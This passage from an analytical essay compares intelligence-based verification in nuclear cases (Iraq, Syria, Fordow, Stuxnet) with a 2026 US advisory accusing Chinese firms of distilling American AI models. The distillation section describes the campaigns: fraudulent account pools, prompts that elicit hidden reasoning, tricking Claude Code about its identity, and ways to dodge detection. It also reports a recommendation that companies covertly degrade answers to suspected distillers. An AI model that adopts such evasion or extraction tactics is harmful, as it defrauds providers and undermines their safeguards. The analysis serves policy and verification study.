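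Confidential tips about Iran's early nuclear program achieved little by themselves. Several governments had briefed the IAEA on possible secret work there since the early 1990s, and the United States reportedly did so again in 2002, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). But inspectors could not verify anything without Iran's permission to visit. Nearly three months after the American briefing, an Iranian opposition group revealed the secret sites at a press conference. The publicity created pressure that the confidential briefings had not, and one of the most intensive inspections in the agency's history followed.

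### Iraq: intercepts, Curveball and forged letters

On February 5, 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American intelligence to the UN Security Council. He played recordings of Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs and displayed drawings of trucks that he said could produce germ weapons.

The recordings were ambiguous. In one, an officer discussed the possibility that inspectors would find "forbidden ammo", which could mean that Iraq was hiding weapons or that it was checking that it had none left. Powell quoted an order to "clean out" the areas, but the State Department's own translation contained only an order to inspect them. Outsiders could not identify the speakers or hear the rest of the conversation. Broadcasting the recordings also revealed to Iraq that the Americans were listening to its officers, which Washington probably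 found easier to accept with war so close.

The claim about the trucks came mainly from Curveball, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and sent reports to Washington, but it did not let the CIA interview him until March 2004. The secrecy that protected him kept even the CIA from judging him properly. Powell called him an eyewitness and said three other sources supported him. American military intelligence had labeled one of those three a fabricator nine months earlier, but the people preparing the speech did not learn of the warning.

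UN inspectors could check part of his story. Three days after the speech, they went to the site where he said he had worked and found a solid wall blocking the route he said trucks used to drive in and out. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

The IAEA took about a month to expose another false claim. In October 2002 the United States had obtained letters in which Niger appeared to agree to sell uranium to Iraq. It gave the agency copies only on February 4, 2003, several weeks after the agency had asked for evidence. IAEA experts compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger and found a wrong letterhead and the signature of a foreign minister who had left office years before the date on the letter. An internet search was enough to reveal some of the mistakes. On March 7 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security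 Council that the documents were not authentic.

ElBaradei writes in his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, that his inspectors had followed up every intelligence lead they received and found nothing. He recalls an Iraqi official, Husam Amin, telling him, "we cannot give you anything more because there is nothing more to give". Amin was right about the weapons, but even after refuting every specific accusation, the inspectors could not rule out a site that nobody had mentioned. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, took until September 2004 to report that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

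### Syria: photographs of a building that no longer existed

In September 2007 Israel bombed a large building in the Syrian desert near Dair Alzour. For more than seven months neither Israel nor the United States said publicly what it was. American officials later said they had feared publicity would push Syria to retaliate.

On April 24, 2008, the CIA released a video containing photographs taken inside and around the building during construction. The photographs showed what looked like a reactor of the North Korean type. Officials did not say who had taken them or how the CIA had obtained them. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel.

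Independent analysts could check some of this evidence themselves. They had located the site in commercial satellite images by October 2007 and compared the building with North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. But the photographs of the inside could have been taken elsewhere. The IAEA received the American evidence only on the day of the public release. ElBaradei complained about the delay and about the bombing, which had prevented his inspectors from seeing the building intact.

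IAEA inspectors visited the site in June 2008 and were never able to inspect it again. *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor* (Schulte, 2010) recounts that Syria had buried the remains. Schulte had been the American ambassador to the IAEA, so he was hardly neutral, but the agency's own reports support much of his account. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles, which the IAEA (2010) judged improbable. The agency also noted that Israel, which could have helped to settle the question, had not yet supplied any information.

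Inspectors found other unexplained uranium particles at a declared research reactor near Damascus. Syria let them return to that reactor but refused further access to the bombed site, citing national sovereignty, according to the Washington Institute. In May 2011, 37 months after the CIA's disclosure, the IAEA concluded that the bombed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council, which took no action.

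The agency's conclusion was more cautious than the CIA's and came three years later, but it was useful because governments that distrusted American intelligence after Iraq could compare that intelligence with results from the agency's own samples. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government allowed visits, and in September 2025 the IAEA reported uranium particles from one of three other places it had suspected were connected to the reactor.

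### Fordow: a plant that stayed in place

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. American, British and French intelligence had known about it for some time when Iran declared it to the IAEA on September 21, 2009, apparently after learning that they had found it. Four days later, the leaders of the three countries jointly announced its existence.

They made public the plant's location, its capacity of about 3,000 centrifuges and their judgment that it was not meant for peaceful purposes, but not how they had found it. American officials said they had waited until construction was far enough along to leave little doubt about the plant's purpose.

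The number of centrifuges at Fordow was evidence that the plant was better suited to making uranium for a bomb than fuel for a power station. If each of its 3,000 machines did about one standard unit of enrichment work a year, the plant would do about 3,000 units a year. A bomb takes about 5,000 units, so Fordow could have produced the uranium for one in less than two years. A large power station needs more than 100,000 units for each year's fuel, which would have taken Fordow more than 30 years. Iran said that it wanted a protected plant in case someone bombed its main one.

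Inspectors arrived on October 26, a month after the announcement, and found a nearly finished hall with no centrifuges yet. The IAEA reported in November that the layout matched what Iran had now declared. Iran said it had started the project in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of construction at the site from as early as 2002. Those images could not show what the builders intended at the time.

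Even with the Fordow plant open to inspectors, the IAEA and Iran disagreed about whether Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA held that Iran should have declared the plant as soon as it decided to build it. Iran answered that in 2007 it had gone back to an older rule, which required a declaration only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA held that Iran could not change the rule alone.

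### Documents that inspectors could not show

From 2005 the United States also gave the IAEA documents that appeared to describe Iranian research on nuclear warheads. To protect the source, it barred inspectors from giving Iran copies of many of them. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not answer evidence it could not examine. An innocent government would have the same complaint, which is a weakness in Carnegie and Carson's remedy.

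LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, a critical commentary, says the documents formed the core of a November 2011 IAEA assessment that persuaded European governments to impose severe sanctions. It questions whether governments that were willing to sabotage Iran's centrifuges would have hesitated to fabricate evidence. Their hostility to the program gives them a motive but does not show that they fabricated anything. In 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked sheet of calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield, presenting it as a sign that Iran was working on a bomb. An article in Foreign Policy (2012) argued that the sheet could not add to the case against Iran because outsiders knew too little about it.

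In 2018, Israeli agents stole a much larger collection, part of Iran's nuclear archive, from a warehouse in Tehran. The Cipher Brief column *UN Watchdog Playing Blind Man's Bluff with Iran's Nuclear Program* says the archive confirmed the IAEA's suspicion that Iran had lied systematically about its weapons work. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, argued that the archive also contained findings the agency could act on.

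Inspectors followed up on these tips by taking samples. Those they took in 2020 at Varamin, where Iran had demolished the buildings in 2004, contained particles of processed uranium. After that, the source of the tip mattered much less, because Iran had to explain the uranium even if it accused Israel of forging documents.

### How accepting intelligence can compromise inspectors

Acton warns that an intelligence service that shares intelligence with inspectors may lose its source, and that the inspectors may come to look like its agents. That suspicion has some basis in history. Vaynman notes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that American and Soviet arms control inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component, and in the 1990s American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

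An inspectorate can also help an intelligence service without leaking anything. If inspectors visit a building after a tip and report finding uranium there, the service learns that its source was right, and if they report finding none, it learns to look elsewhere.

In June 2025 Iran claimed to have obtained Israeli documents showing that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Outsiders could not authenticate the documents. That month the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later bombed Fordow. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said its report could hardly be a basis for military action.

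The accusation about the pretext is easier to assess than the one about the names, because the report and the vote were public. Israel cited the agency's findings, but that does not show that the agency meant to help Israel. In July Iran suspended cooperation by law, and the inspectors left within days. An AI inspectorate that relied on American tips about China, or Chinese tips about the United States, could lose access in the same way even if it handled every tip properly.

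### What inspectors could examine, and how quickly

| Accusation | Wait for a visit | What inspectors could examine | Time to a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball's germ trucks | 3 days | Buildings and the wall | 15 months, when the CIA withdrew the reports |
| Uranium from Niger | No visit needed | The letters, and genuine ones to compare them with | 31 days after the IAEA received them |
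| Syrian reactor | 60 days | Soil samples and satellite images | 37 months |
| Fordow | 31 days | The plant itself | 52 days for its layout |

The delays before inspections in Syria and at Fordow did limited damage because nuclear work leaves traces that are hard to remove. Syria buried a reactor but left some particles behind, and Iran could not move a hall built inside a mountain. DeepSeek's V3 training run took about 57 days, so a developer could have started a similar run on the day of the CIA's Syrian disclosure and finished before inspectors arrived. Such a run would have passed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose within the month that inspectors took to reach Fordow.

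After a training run ends, the data center looks the same as before and the chips are used for other work. The developer can delete the training logs in minutes. Electricity bills and staff members' memories are harder to erase, but the bills show only that the chips were busy. Copying the weights leaves even less evidence, because the original file doesn't change and inspectors have no physical traces to sample like the uranium particles found in Syria.

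Much of the case against a developer would have to rest on a stolen training log, which would be harder to authenticate than the letters from Niger. The IAEA showed that those letters were forged by comparing them with genuine letters and public facts. Only the accused developer has the genuine log, and it would have a strong incentive to call the stolen one a forgery.

An agreement could deal with part of this by requiring developers to file a cryptographic fingerprint of each training log with an international body as the run proceeds. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the string, and nobody can work out the file's contents from it. If an intelligence service later obtained a log whose fingerprint matched the one on file, the developer could not plausibly claim that the service had forged it. The body could compare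 the fingerprints in private, so the developer need not learn that anyone had a copy.

A match would prove only that the stolen log was the one the developer had filed, and a careful cheat would have filed a false log. The method would work best against a developer that kept an accurate log but described the run falsely to inspectors. A developer that hid a run completely would file no fingerprint, so the body would have nothing to compare with the stolen log.

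## The US advisory of September 2026 on Chinese AI developers

A government has better evidence than a stolen training log when the accused has left traces on computers in that government's own country. The NSA, CISA and FBI made an accusation of this kind on September 8, 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, advises American companies on defending their networks.

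The agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their own models on American models' answers, a technique called distillation. They object to companies that disguise who they are and send American models huge numbers of requests, against the terms of use, to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. Developers also routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and the agencies do not object to this.

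### The six companies and the models named

| Company | Period | American models named | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | V3 and R1: reasoning, writing, legal work |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and K3: programming, mathematics |
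| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen: programming, customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several Claude and Gemini models | M2: reasoning, programming |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 9, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Step 4: programming, carrying out tasks with software tools |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

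The agencies gave the total only as "billions of tokens" across "millions of exchanges", where an exchange is a request and the model's answer. They stated most of their claims as fact, but wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for American intelligence analysts, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%.

Some of the details cannot be right as written. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when only some of the GPT-4 versions among the 12 models on the list were available. Two others on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies gave. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek kept updating during 2025.

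CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* repeats the count of 18 models for Moonshot, but two of the names, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, belong to the same Google model. OpenAI published the weights of another, GPT-oss-20b, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an account.

These mistakes do not refute the accusation, but they may be a clue to its origin. Google would not have listed one of its own models twice, so the agencies may have copied the names from someone else's labels, such as a reseller's menu or the settings in a Chinese developer's software.

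### Anthropic's earlier figures

Anthropic had already published more exact numbers for its own service. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation to US lawmakers the same month, according to The Express Tribune.

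Euronext reported that Anthropic, in a June 10 letter to two senators, accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's two totals add up to about 45 million, so they alone would account for the agencies' "millions of exchanges".

The accounts in the Alibaba case averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding the campaign by looking for unusually active accounts. VPN Central reports that in the February cases Anthropic linked accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and metadata about researchers.

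The totals do not show how much of the traffic was distillation. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software, and such a tool can send dozens of requests for a single task. If 300 engineers each gave it ten tasks a day and each task took 50 requests, they would produce 13 million exchanges in under three months. VPN Central also notes that the fraudulent accounts mixed distillation with legitimate requests.

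The content of the requests is better evidence of distillation than their number. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies describe thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, as well as prompts that ask a model to narrate its reasoning step by step, although American developers restrict access to that reasoning. A million answers on one topic would be far more useful as training data than to an engineer fixing a program.

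### What the companies' own records could show

An American developer can see who opened an account, how they paid, where they connected from and what they asked. Much of the advisory could have come from such records. For example, the agencies say MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, as Anthropic had reported in February. They also say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product, and the text of those requests would have been in Anthropic's logs.

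Other details are harder to see from one company's records. The agencies describe central systems that choose among American models and sellers by price and availability, remove identifying information, and switch routes when one is blocked. They say StepFun spread its requests across pools of employee accounts. Several American developers and cloud companies could probably reconstruct much of this by comparing records, though a source inside one of the Chinese companies could describe it more directly.

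American logs would not show what Moonshot did with GPT-4o's answers after receiving them. To know that the answers were used to train Kimi K2, the agencies would need training records, intercepted messages or an employee's account. Without such evidence, they must have inferred it from the content and timing of the requests. The NSA's participation makes it plausible that the agencies used secret intelligence but does not prove it.

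The entry on Alibaba suggests that the advisory drew on more than Anthropic's letter, because it describes distillation in late 2025 and the letter describes a campaign the following spring. An April White House memo, which PC Gamer quotes, also said that the government "has information indicating" industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mostly based in China.

| Claim | How the agencies stated it | Probable evidence | What would test it |
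|---|---|---|---|
| The companies sent millions of requests and disguised their origin | As fact | American companies' logs and payment records | An independent check of a sample of accounts |
| They trained particular models on the answers | As fact | The content of the requests, perhaps with secret intelligence | The Chinese companies' training records |
| Distillation is the "critical core" of their development | As a conclusion from scale and sophistication | The two claims above | Training a model with and without the American answers |
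| The Chinese government knew | "Likely" | Not disclosed | Messages between officials and the companies |

### Publishing evidence without losing the source

Company records ease the disclosure dilemma because the accused developer already knows what requests it sent. When Anthropic publishes the total number of requests, it reveals that it has connected the accounts, but it puts no informant at risk and can keep recording new requests.

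The same records could also help keep an intelligence source secret. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* describes the White House's plan to share government information with AI companies. If the NSA learned of a campaign from an intercepted message, it could tell a company which accounts to examine. The company could then publish what it found in its own logs. The IAEA does something similar when a confidential tip leads its inspectors to uranium.

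Disclosure can still help distillers avoid detection. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs the agencies published, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. A distiller can easily program its accounts to pause at night. The American companies probably miss some campaigns already, since Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that their efforts to detect and prevent misuse had met with "mixed success".

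Readers also have to trust the published totals, because they cannot count the exchanges themselves. Anthropic could let an independent examiner check a sample of the accounts, including the payments and addresses that link them to a particular company, without publishing any customer's messages. The examiner's findings would be much stronger evidence than another government endorsement.

These records would be of limited use for verifying an AI agreement. They exist only because Chinese developers used American services, so they would not reveal a prohibited model that a developer trained on its own data. China could not check American developers this way unless those developers used Chinese services, and a Chinese developer gets no record of how people use an open model after downloading it.

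### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The agencies conclude from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the critical core of the six companies' AI development. The scale looks smaller when compared with the amount of text used to train a model. If each of Anthropic's 45 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the length assumed earlier for DeepSeek's distillation examples, they would total about 225 billion tokens, split among four companies. That is about 1.5% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's training text. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to about 0.005%, though it may have taken far more from other American developers.

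But distillation does not need much text. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times as many as the examples DeepSeek used to teach smaller models to reason. The volume is therefore consistent with distillation being either essential or a useful shortcut for companies that could have managed without it. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves a model, and that the benefit probably varies with the ability copied and the model's design.

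Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was in use by July. Fable 5's answers could therefore have improved K3 late in its training, but they cannot have supplied the knowledge that a base model takes months to learn. The agencies may be right about K3 if "core" means the last stage of training, which makes a model good at programming or mathematics, but they are probably wrong if it means most of what goes into the model.

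The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The fees for that data were probably small. At $15 per million tokens, a price Anthropic has charged for the output of its Sonnet models, even 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. The agencies' point makes more sense if they meant what American companies had spent to develop the models that generated the data. DeepSeek, like any other customer, did not pay that cost.

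Only the Chinese developers could settle the question directly, by training the same model with and without American models' answers and comparing the results. Outsiders could watch what happens when American companies block the accounts. The claim would look much stronger if Chinese models then fell further behind on the abilities the agencies listed but not on others, and weaker if they kept pace even though the blocking had worked.

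### The accusers' interests

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was asking the government for protection against Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and that existing export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation. In a June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, sent ahead of a hearing on AI, Anthropic argued that distillation would help China match Anthropic's advanced Mythos Preview model. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might worry that competitors can copy its product cheaply.

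The government also has a competitive interest. CISA's acting director said the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the April memo came a month before President Trump was due in Beijing. The advisory appeared shortly before US-China talks on AI security, and Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* said the talks probably explained its timing.

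American developers have also trained on other people's work without permission. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organizations are suing them over this. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. This weakens the moral complaint against the Chinese companies but has no bearing on whether they opened the accounts.

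The accusers' motives give more reason to doubt the "critical core" claim than to doubt the traffic figures. If Anthropic had invented 28.8 million exchanges, a lawsuit or an insider could expose it. It would be hard to catch the agencies exaggerating how much the exchanges had helped.

### China's reply and what followed

China's embassy in Washington had already called the April memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the advisory, the embassy's spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Their silence proves little, since admitting to distillation would invite lawsuits and denying it might require a company to explain where its training data came from.

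The reply also did not settle the claim about the Chinese government. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the practice, and The Next Web stresses that they alleged only awareness. CyberScoop describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by political leaders in Beijing, which is a stronger claim than "likely" awareness.

The two governments kept talking after the accusation. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a bilateral dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, Reuters reported. The Next Web had expected talk of sanctions to follow the advisory. The American trade measures of November (the license rule for rented computing power and the blacklisting of Megaspeed) dealt with access to chips.

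According to Help Net Security, the agencies also recommended that American companies give suspected distillers shallower reasoning or quietly switch them to weaker models. If a company has confirmed malicious distillation, it can alter its answers without telling the customer. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

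Altered answers could help to prove distillation if they contained harmless quirks that later appeared in a Chinese model. They could also make that model worse, and its engineers might spend weeks looking for a mistake in their own work. An American company that degraded a model this way would be using its view of a foreign AI program to secretly damage it.

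## Stuxnet and the use of intelligence access for sabotage

Stuxnet is the best-known case of governments apparently using intelligence access to a foreign program to damage it. The malicious software attacked Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, at Natanz. The attackers first learned how the plant's control computers worked, then made its centrifuges break while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual.

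### Who says what about the attack

Security companies analyzed Stuxnet's code after its discovery in 2010, so what it was built to do is well documented. The code did not reveal who wrote it, so its origin is not well documented. The main account is a June 2012 New York Times article based on unnamed participants, which D'Ascanio (2015) abridges in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. It describes an American and Israeli operation, code-named Olympic Games, that began under President George W. Bush and continued under President Barack Obama. The Washington Post, citing officials, also attributed the attack to the two countries that week, according to Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012).

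The United States and Israel have not acknowledged their part in Stuxnet, according to *Tajno orožje za napad na Iran, o katerem niso smeli govoriti* (2026), a Slovenian news article from April. In 2010 Iran admitted that a cyberattack had affected some of its centrifuges, but not that Stuxnet had attacked Natanz. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, cautions that the story of Stuxnet rests on opaque and selectively available sources. Participants who talk to reporters also have an interest in making their operation look clever.

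### From mapping the plant to damaging it

The participants dated the idea to 2006. By then Bush's false accusations against Iraq had left him little credibility to accuse Iran in public, and sabotage had the advantage of not requiring him to convince anyone.

Natanz kept its control computers off the internet. The attackers first sent in a program called a beacon, which did no damage. The journalist David Sanger told GBH (2012) that it drew up a blueprint of the plant's electronics and sent it back to the NSA. The Americans then tested their attack on centrifuges that Libya had bought from the Khan network and surrendered in 2003. They spread the tests over several national laboratories so that the staff would not work out the purpose.

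Accounts differ on how the software got into the plant. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that a Dutch mole installed it in the fall of 2007. Gupta, in *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare, and why it still matters*, describes infected computers belonging to five supplier companies whose staff often visited Natanz. Both could be right, since there were several versions of the software.

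The earliest known version was apparently active by late 2007 and interfered with valves in a third of the centrifuges in one section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that this could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying so many that the operators became suspicious. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed, with weeks of normal running between attacks. It recorded normal readings beforehand and showed them to the control room during an attack. According to the New York Times, American intercepts later showed that the Iranians were mystified when centrifuges began to fail in 2008. The attackers had hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence.

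Stuxnet's code contains good evidence of its target. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, point out that it gives a normal speed of 1,064 turns a second. An official from a government following Iran's program had given them the same figure for Iran's centrifuges two years earlier. The code also looked for particular control equipment. Iran had never told the IAEA which control equipment it used at Natanz, and had not let inspectors examine it closely. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew details of the plant that IAEA inspectors did not.

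In June 2010 a Belarusian malware expert, Sergey Ulasen, identified the worm after it had spread far beyond Iran. The participants blamed a programming error that let it copy itself to an engineer's computer and from there to the internet. Obama was told that nobody knew how much Iran had learned, and he ordered the attacks to continue.

### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. Nobody outside Iran counted the broken machines, so Albright and colleagues inferred the number from the IAEA's quarterly reports, which list how many cascades (groups of 164 centrifuges) were running. The reports showed problems in module A26, a section of the plant with 18 cascades.

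| Time of the IAEA's count | A26 cascades enriching uranium | Connected but not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Late January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the 8,692 then installed.

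Iran's centrifuges also broke without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA said that about 10% could fail in a year, or roughly 220 every three months across the whole plant. A loss of 1,000 in one winter would be four to five times the normal rate, but the same loss spread over a year would hardly stand out. The case for sabotage therefore depends partly on how quickly the machines failed, and the IAEA's counts suggest that they failed quickly.

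Another possible explanation is that Iran built A26 from poor parts, though it would be odd for the centrifuges to run for months and then fail together. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), a technical study of the code, Langner warns that nobody knows how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected and that the problems of 2009 could have had a completely different cause. Iran's statements give limited support to the Stuxnet explanation. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". The head of Iran's atomic agency said that Westerners had sent a virus "one year and several months ago", which fits a loss in the winter of 2009–10, but he claimed that it had done no harm.

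The New York Times account gives a similar number but a different date. Its sources said that nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning stopped working in the summer of 2010, after the worm had escaped. The sources may have misremembered, or there may have been a second loss that Iran repaired between inspections. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) discusses a mysterious halt to all enrichment at Natanz that November, for which Stuxnet is only one possible cause.

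### How much time Iran lost

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to five years or more. American officials claimed eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal. The security company Kaspersky suggested five years or more.

Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that Stuxnet's effect was small. She uses the IAEA's inventories of the plant, which she considers the most credible evidence available, and finds that the plant's performance improved every year, including when Stuxnet was supposedly breaking centrifuges. She concedes that it might have improved faster without the attack, but says "it is evident that there was no setback during that period" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*).

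Albright and colleagues partly agree. They found that production of enriched uranium rose significantly in the same months that the A26 cascades disappeared. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) summarizes a later report in which they called the attack's effect significant but said it had not stopped Iran's stockpile from growing. The Cato Institute puts the stockpile at 839 kg in 2008 and 8,271 kg in 2013.

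Growth in output does not rule out a delay, because Iran might have produced even more without Stuxnet. But the output of 1,000 centrifuges was small. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) reports that Iran later needed 5,860 machines to make about 150 kg a month. At that rate, 1,000 machines make about 26 kg a month. Losing them for six months would have cut output by about 150 kg, or one month's output from the whole plant.

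A delay of eighteen months would therefore have to come mostly from other effects, such as slower expansion and the time engineers spent looking for faults that did not exist. These effects were probably real but are hard to measure. Limited materials may also have mattered. Albright's institute estimated that Iran could build only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in all, according to the Iran Times, so 1,000 machines would have been 7–8% of that total.

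Barzashka also thinks the attack was badly timed, since Iran was not about to make weapons-grade uranium in 2009 or 2010 and a short delay was worth little. That seems right if the purpose was to stop a bomb, but if it was to buy time for negotiations, as Zero Day maintains, even a modest delay had some value. Iran did not, however, agree to an interim freeze of parts of its program until November 2013.

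Her boldest claim is that Stuxnet was a net benefit to Iran, if Iran wanted a bomb, because it made the Iranians more careful and led the rest of the world to believe the program was crippled. It plausibly did make the Iranians more careful, but the claim about the rest of the world fits poorly with what governments did next. Europe imposed severe sanctions after the IAEA's assessment of November 2011, and other attacks on the program followed. A fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-fourths of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and an explosion caused a blackout there the next spring, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. In 2025 the United States bombed Fordow.

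### The cybersecurity dilemma

If Iranian technicians had found the beacon before the attack, they would have seen a program that only gathered information. They could reasonably have called it espionage and failed to expect the sabotage that followed. Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that, because of this kind of uncertainty, a state that breaks into a rival's network only to protect itself may make the rival fear an attack, and that both may end up less secure although neither wanted to harm the other.

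A state can build a missile at home and decide later where to aim it, but to do serious, targeted damage through a computer network, it usually has to get into that network well in advance, study it and adapt its software to what it finds. A state that only wants the option of attacking in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

Natanz fits this well, since the attackers registered the internet addresses they would use to communicate with Stuxnet in November 2005, about two years before the mole is said to have installed it. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen reviews, makes the related argument that an attacker who wants a cyber operation to be faster, more damaging or easier to control has to give up some of the other two, so such operations tend to be too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be of much use. Jason Healey replies that they look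 weak only because states have not yet tried for worse effects.

Cruder attacks need far less preparation. Buchanan notes that the attackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than an intruder with purely defensive aims would have. This makes the defender's position worse, because an intruder who broke in only to observe could do that much damage the same day.

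Buchanan argues that access for watching and access for attacking look alike. In his best example, the NSA wanted to defend American networks, so it broke into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned who their past victims were, whom they planned to attack next and what tools they used. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered how the Chinese would have interpreted the intrusion if they had discovered it.

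An intruder verifying a program and one preparing sabotage may have the same access, but they often use it differently. A government checking whether Iran kept its commitments needed to know how many centrifuges were running and how far they enriched the uranium. It had little need to know the exact type of equipment that set their speed, which the Stuxnet code looked for. The table below suggests how a defender might use such differences.

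| What the defender finds | Suggests watching | Suggests preparation for attack | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the intruder copied | Reports, messages, test results | Layouts of controls, alarms and backups | A careful spy also maps a network to avoid detection |
| Networks it entered | Those that hold secrets | Those that run equipment and hold few secrets | Some networks do both |
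| Software it left behind | Tools that copy and send files | Tools that change settings or delete files | The intruder can add these later |
| Changes it made | Only those that hide its presence | Small trials of commands | A spy can break something by accident |

These signs are better at revealing preparations for an attack than at ruling one out. A tool built to disable alarms is hard to explain as espionage, but an intruder who has not installed one could still do so later.

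### Volt Typhoon

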